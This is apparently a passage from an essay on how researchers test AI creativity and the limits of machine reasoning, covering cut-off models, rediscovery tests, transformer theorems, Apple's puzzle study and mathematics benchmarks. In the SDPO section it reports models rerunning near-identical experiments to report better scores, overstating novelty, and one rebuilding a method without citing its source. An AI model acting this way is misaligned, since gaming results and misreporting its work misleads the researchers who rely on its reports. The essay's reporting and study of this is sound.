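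Researchers then have to check that no later text has slipped into the training data. A book from 1890 may survive only in a modern edition whose preface explains what happened next. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for this with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. One measure is the surprise of each event's description, calculated as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives to the next piece of text. A probability of one half counts as 1 bit and one eighth as 3 bits. Surprise should rise for events after the cut-off, and it did, although it began to rise slightly before. The researchers also asked the model about each event directly. A correct answer about an event in 1920 reveals a leak, but a correct answer about one in 1880 does not rule out a leak, because the model could have learned it from a later book.

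*Lüshi-1840* (2026) measures surprise in a model of classical Chinese with a cut-off in 1840, using year-by-year histories that scholars compiled after the cut-off. Surprise was higher for the later years, as it should be. But it was also higher for those years in other models of older text, including some whose training did not stop at 1840. A rise in surprise is therefore not enough to show that a cut-off has held.

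The test question can also give the model hints. Someone who asks a model trained only on text up to 1904 what would follow if every observer measured the same speed of light has already supplied one of Einstein's two main assumptions. Even a neutral question reveals that there is something to find. Judges can also contribute to the discovery, because they already know which idea is right. If the model produces the right idea once in 10,000 attempts, a modern physicist will pick it out, but a physicist in 1904 would have had to find it among 9,999 others without knowing what to look for.

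### A rediscovery test with a recent cut-off

The historical projects mostly enforce and measure the cut-off. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a direct attempt at rediscovery using modern models and a recent invention, SDPO, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave two models that had not seen the SDPO paper, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of processor time each and no internet access. The models could invent any method, but it had to improve on a strong existing one by as much as SDPO does.

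Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading and 15 per cent after a correction for how slowly its method ran, and it seems to have copied earlier methods to get that far. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments and reported the better scores. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of twenty identical runs will on average be almost 1.9 points above the true value, so a useless method can easily look like a discovery. Both models' reports also overstated how new their methods were.

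By the time Epoch AI finished, the companies had released newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without citing its source. Owen and Bye recognized the source because Astra had searched the code it was given for the name "SDPO"; otherwise, they might have credited it with inventing the method.

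These newer models still did not match the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. The low scores therefore do not show that the models lacked ideas. A model that can't make SDPO work even with instructions would probably also fail to implement an equally good idea of its own. Any rediscovery test needs a comparison like this, in which another copy of the model receives the idea and only has to implement it.

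### Ideas a panel cannot recognise

A panel of experts can give credit only for what it recognises. Suppose two systems each submit 100 ideas. The first submits 40 good ideas that the panel understands and 60 worthless ones. The second submits the same 40, 30 worthless ones, and 30 good ones that no panellist understands. If the panel credits only the ideas it can see are good, both systems score 40. If it gives high marks for novelty to anything puzzling, it also rewards nonsense. Averaging the marks cannot reveal the extra 30 good ideas, because the marks do not distinguish them from worthless ones.

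Better experts would recognise more ideas, but they would still miss some, as would a panel of AI judges. Professional commentators first took AlphaGo's shoulder hit for a mistake. A historical cut-off avoids this problem for old discoveries because the judges already know the answer, but it can only credit ideas that people have since had. To detect an idea that is still beyond the experts, a test needs a measure of success that does not depend on their understanding it.

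Carrying out an idea can provide a measure of its worth. Under Epoch AI's test, any training method that raised the scores enough would have counted, however strange it was. The 2025 study by Si and colleagues relied only partly on execution, because a panel still decided what the experimental results were worth. Execution works well for ideas that combine or explore. It is less reliable for ideas that transform, since a new framework may change what is worth measuring, and the old measure may then give it a low score.

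Problems with checkable answers make even better tests, where they exist. The Jacobian conjecture had been open for 87 years, so a counterexample was almost certainly new, and arithmetic was enough to verify it. This kind of test works however the machine reached its answer, including through transformational creativity, but it does not show which kind of creativity the machine used. Mathematicians could not see that the Jacobian counterexample rests on multiplying polynomials until Tao and others had explained it.

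Shalyt and colleagues suggest that people might use data compression to recognise a discovery they can't interpret. A theory is useful in this sense if its length, plus the length of whatever it leaves unexplained, is less than the length of the raw data. For example, a short program can replace a list of the first million digits of π. A judge only has to run the program, compare the output with the list and count the characters. A large saving is very unlikely to be luck. If the decoding method is fixed in advance, fewer than one in 2^(k−1) random bit strings can be shortened by k bits or more, which is less than one in a million for k = 21. To count as new, the theory would have to compress the data more than the shortest description people already had. This measure suits theories that predict recorded data, but it can't be used to assess a moral argument or a plan nobody has tried.

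Measuring later impact can detect all three kinds, because an idea that transforms a field changes what other people in it do. But that impact can take decades to appear. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists mostly ignored them until 1900, so a citation count after ten years would have been near zero. An idea can also be popular and wrong, as Ptolemy's astronomy was for more than a thousand years.

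Impact may be the only test of whether a research question is good, and good questions are an important kind of idea. The other tests, which involve carrying out an idea or solving a problem with a checkable answer, start from a question that somebody has already chosen. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared new models with the published work of a leading political scientist. They found that the models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. People had to judge those questions, and they could easily have missed one whose importance will only become clear when somebody answers it.

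## How the limits of machine reasoning are tested

People who claim that machines cannot do something may rely on a theorem about their design, a controlled test or a record of past failures. A theorem can cover every system of a given design, including systems nobody has built yet, if its assumptions hold. A controlled test can show how particular models' performance changes as a task gets harder. A record of past failures shows only that nothing tried by a certain date had worked.

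### What a transformer can do in one pass

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer turns each word or word fragment of the text so far into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, each list can draw on information from the lists before it. The last layer gives the next word. One trip through the layers is called a pass.

A longer text gives each layer of a transformer more to process, but it does not add layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys theorems that derive an exact limit from this. A transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, the yes-or-no questions that a circuit can answer in a fixed number of stages, however long the question is. The circuit may use "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates, and the number of gates may grow no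 faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a long list of rearrangements, such as "swap the first and third cups". The problem is to find the final order, applying each instruction to the result of the one before. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) notes that researchers widely believe TC⁰ does not include this problem, but proves that a transformer can solve it if it may write a number of intermediate steps proportional to the list's length. The transformer can write down the order of the cups after each instruction, so each step involves only one rearrangement.

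Transformers can solve harder problems when they can write more steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that if the number of written steps may grow as any fixed power of the question's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in PTIME, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows in the same way. The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. At each step, the transformer writes down what the computer did and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the computer's current position, the transformer adds up the earlier moves, finds the last time the computer was there, and looks up what the computer wrote then.

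These results assume that the number of layers is fixed, that the text can be any length, and that the precision of the numbers inside the transformer grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The PTIME result also assumes a simpler rule for combining information from different positions than real models use. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than PTIME, so it is still a conjecture that one pass is not enough for the cups. Even if it is true, it is about handling lists of every length, and a particular model might still manage a list of fifty.

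*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) adds that a transformer may be able in principle to carry out a method that training never teaches it. The limits on what transformers can compute also limit what they can learn through training.

The one-pass theorem is therefore weak evidence about today's models, which often write thousands of words before they answer. The PTIME limit applies to them, but equally to any other computer that works for the same number of steps. Neither theorem distinguishes new ideas from old ones.

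### Apple's puzzles

The best-known controlled test came from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems that they could make harder by a known amount and that models were unlikely to have memorised from published exams. They chose four puzzles:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and never onto a smaller one.
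- In Checkers Jumping, equal numbers of red and blue pieces swap ends along a line with one empty space.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The player has to move the top n − 1 disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it, so each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one.

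The researchers collected 25 answers per model at each level of difficulty, and a program checked every move. They compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without written reasoning, and also tested other reasoning models. On the easiest puzzles, the versions without written reasoning did as well or better. Written reasoning helped on harder puzzles, but once the puzzles passed a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their length limit.

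Two other results were more surprising. Telling the models how to solve the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped them. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it usually went wrong after about four moves of a River Crossing puzzle that takes only eleven. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. They conclude that current methods may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

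*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, takes the study as evidence that such models have only a remote chance of reaching human-level general intelligence. It also concedes that many people make mistakes with eight disks. A person who makes a mistake may still understand the puzzle and have just lost track of a disk.

### Correct answers marked wrong

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a three-person boat cannot get six or more pairs across under the rules. The test would have falsely rejected a model that correctly answered "impossible", giving it the same zero as a model that put the wrong people in the boat. A better model could not have scored higher on these puzzles.

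Lawsen's other main objection was that the required answers were too long. A move takes about ten tokens (the words or word fragments a model writes), and the models could write at most 64,000. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens, and thirteen need about 82,000, which exceeds the limit. But most models had already failed by nine disks, which need only about 5,000. Lawsen attributes this to models sometimes stopping before they reached the limit, and one wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. When asked instead for a program that prints the solution for fifteen disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran few trials.

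In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks. They also answered the objection about length by showing that in Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the model could have reached its output limit. Most models also failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which is solvable, so the faulty puzzles exaggerated the failure but did not cause it.

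Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable River Crossing puzzles. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. That puzzle is long but simple, because one pair can stay in the boat and take the others across one pair at a time. The model had much more trouble with five pairs and a three-seat boat, where there are few safe moves. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. But the model also began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, so output length does not fully explain those failures either.

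A model may also fail because it abandons the task. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six models 270 Tower of Hanoi problems that fitted within their limits. A panel of language models then sorted the failures into wrong solutions and attempts that the model abandoned, stating that it lacked room. Abandoned attempts made up 73.4 per cent of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66.3 per cent for DeepSeek R1, but only 10.7 per cent for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. Further training on solutions without such statements more than halved abandonment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two of the main models in Apple's study, were thus unusually prone to abandoning problems, a tendency that training could partly correct.

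### How later models do on the puzzles

A model's accuracy can collapse on longer puzzles even if it is equally reliable at every move. If it makes each move correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, it will solve the eight-disk puzzle in 77 per cent of attempts, the ten-disk puzzle in 36 per cent and the twelve-disk puzzle in 2 per cent. Small improvements in reliability therefore make much longer tasks possible. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps of a simple task models could complete in a single reply. GPT-5 completed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Models that did not write out their reasoning could complete only a few, as one would expect from the theorems about a single pass.

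Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using fairly small models. They asked for one move at a time and repeated each request until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the right answer wins the vote with probability

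pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

For p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote picks a wrong move about once in 100 million moves, so the whole solution has about a 99 per cent chance of having no mistakes. Without voting, the model would probably make a mistake within the first hundred moves.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that voting fails in Checkers Jumping, where most moves are easy but models get a few hard ones wrong more often than not. The typical mistake was to lose or add a piece when copying a long row of the same colour. Pushkin and Abbé had the models predict eight moves ahead from several recent positions and combined the predictions. With this help, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 17 pieces of each colour, which takes 323 moves, in 80 per cent of runs. In Apple's study, models' accuracy had collapsed with four pieces of each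 colour, which takes 24 moves.

People supplied much of the structure in both experiments. Meyerson and colleagues divided the task into single moves, and Pushkin and Abbé explained the winning strategy in the prompt. The results show that the models could carry out a long plan, but not that they could have found it. Blocks World is a better test of planning, and *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed on its puzzles. The barriers that Shojaee and colleagues suspected were largely problems of reliability, at least on these puzzles.

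### Several attempts at the same problem

A model that fails once may succeed on another attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10 per cent and a pass@20 of about 88 per cent. Researchers average each figure over all the problems in a test.

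Comparing pass@k for small and large k shows how a model's failures are spread across problems. In *FrontierCS* (2025), GPT 5.1 Thinking solved 57 per cent of research problems in computer science with one attempt and 84 per cent with five. If its chance of success had been 57 per cent on every problem, five attempts would have solved almost 99 per cent of them, so some problems must have been much harder for it than others.

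In 2025, pass@k was central to a dispute about reinforcement learning. Both sides agreed that this training makes models more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested whether it also teaches them new ways to reason. The researchers gave trained models and their base models, the versions before reinforcement learning, many attempts at each problem. They concluded that the base models already contained all the trained models' lines of reasoning, and that training had left the models unable to solve some problems they could solve before.

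Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each one time in ten. After training, the model solves the first problem nine times in ten and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for anyone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more problems if someone can pick out its correct answers. Results for a large k, the number of attempts, need caution because a model can also succeed by luck. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses have a 63 per cent chance of including it.

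The phrase "already present" is also problematic. A language model gives almost every possible text some chance, however small, so with enough attempts it would eventually write any proof. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, which also give every legal game some chance, but nobody would conclude that the program's openings were already present in random play. The dispute is therefore about which problems a model can solve in a practical number of attempts.

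*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes that training has extended a model's reasoning capacity if the trained model solves problems that its base model could not solve in the same large number of attempts. The paper accepts that standard reinforcement learning often fails this test, because the hardest problems, like NetHack, give the model no successes to learn from. It argues that a curriculum, which arranges the training in stages, can overcome this. For example, practice on easier problems might raise the chance of solving a hard one from one in ten million to one in fifty. The model would then have about a 28 per cent chance of solving it at least once in sixteen attempts, and could start to learn from that success.

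Apple's study also gives some support to this side. On an older set of mathematics problems, models with and without reasoning training did about equally well when they could write the same total amount, but on puzzles of medium difficulty, the models with reasoning training did better. So the 2025 finding may be right about the models and problems the researchers tested without being a general limit on reinforcement learning. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 show that trained systems can find what no person had found, but those systems also used search and proof checkers, so the discoveries do not show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

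### What the record was worth

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that the best score was about 5 per cent when the tier appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version. It also solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Every model had failed a long list of the problems in July 2025, but this did not show that those problems were beyond the reach of language models.

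Benchmark problems have known answers, which can leak into training data. The First Proof project avoids this by asking mathematicians for research problems they have solved but whose solutions they have never posted online. Tao describes the second batch of ten problems, which the organisers gave to four AI systems using models that were public on May 28, 2026. Experts refereed the solutions like papers and passed those that were essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

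The seven successes include any problem that at least one of the four systems solved, so any one system may have solved fewer. Ten problems are also a small sample. If the four systems together could solve only half of all such problems, they would still solve seven or more out of ten about one time in six. But the conditions were fixed and the organisers also reported the failures, which makes the result more informative than most. Tao complains that companies and researchers usually announce only their successes, and often do not disclose how many attempts they made or how much human help the systems had.

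Even a good record can mislead an expert about what will happen next. As Zador recounts, Tao said in March 2026 that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. In a podcast in October, he said solving the hypothesis would still take something beyond current AI. He thought people and machines together might make further progress around 2050. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis five weeks after the podcast.

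Tao knew the evidence as well as anyone, and his forecast fitted it. No system had publicly come close to a proof, and mathematicians had failed for more than 160 years. But those failures were evidence about the methods that people and machines had already tried. His failed forecast shows that when systems are improving quickly, the fact that none has come close is weak evidence that none will succeed soon. It does not show that every forecast of a limit will fail, and people are more likely to retell the embarrassing ones.

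Popper pointed out that one counterexample can refute a general claim, but no number of confirming cases can prove it. This also applies to claims about what machines cannot do, since one verified machine proof of a theorem refutes the claim that machines cannot prove it. But one success does not show how reliable the system is, so researchers also need to count how many attempts it made.

### Questions that nobody can answer

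FrontierMath and First Proof both rely on answers that somebody already has. In mathematics, a proof checker can replace an answer key. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that somebody still has to check the formal statement and determine whether the result is new and how much of the work people did. It recommends recording the model, its tools, the computing it used and every human intervention.

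A tester could follow this advice by choosing 200 open conjectures in advance and having experts write each one in Lean, together with its negation. The system would get credit for proving either, since some of the conjectures may be false. The tester would publish the result of every attempt. If the system settled 30 of the 200, she would know it could solve at least 15 per cent of them under those conditions.

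She would know much less about the other 170. Some may be unsolvable, like River Crossing with six pairs, because the usual axioms may not be enough to prove or disprove the conjecture. Nobody can remove these problems from the list without first identifying them. The tester could add some unpublished problems of the kind First Proof uses, whose answers only the contributors know. If the system failed on those, she could be sure that the problems were solvable. But a problem that one mathematician has recently solved is probably easier than one that nobody has solved in fifty years, so success on the added problems would not show how well the system should do on the unsolved ones.
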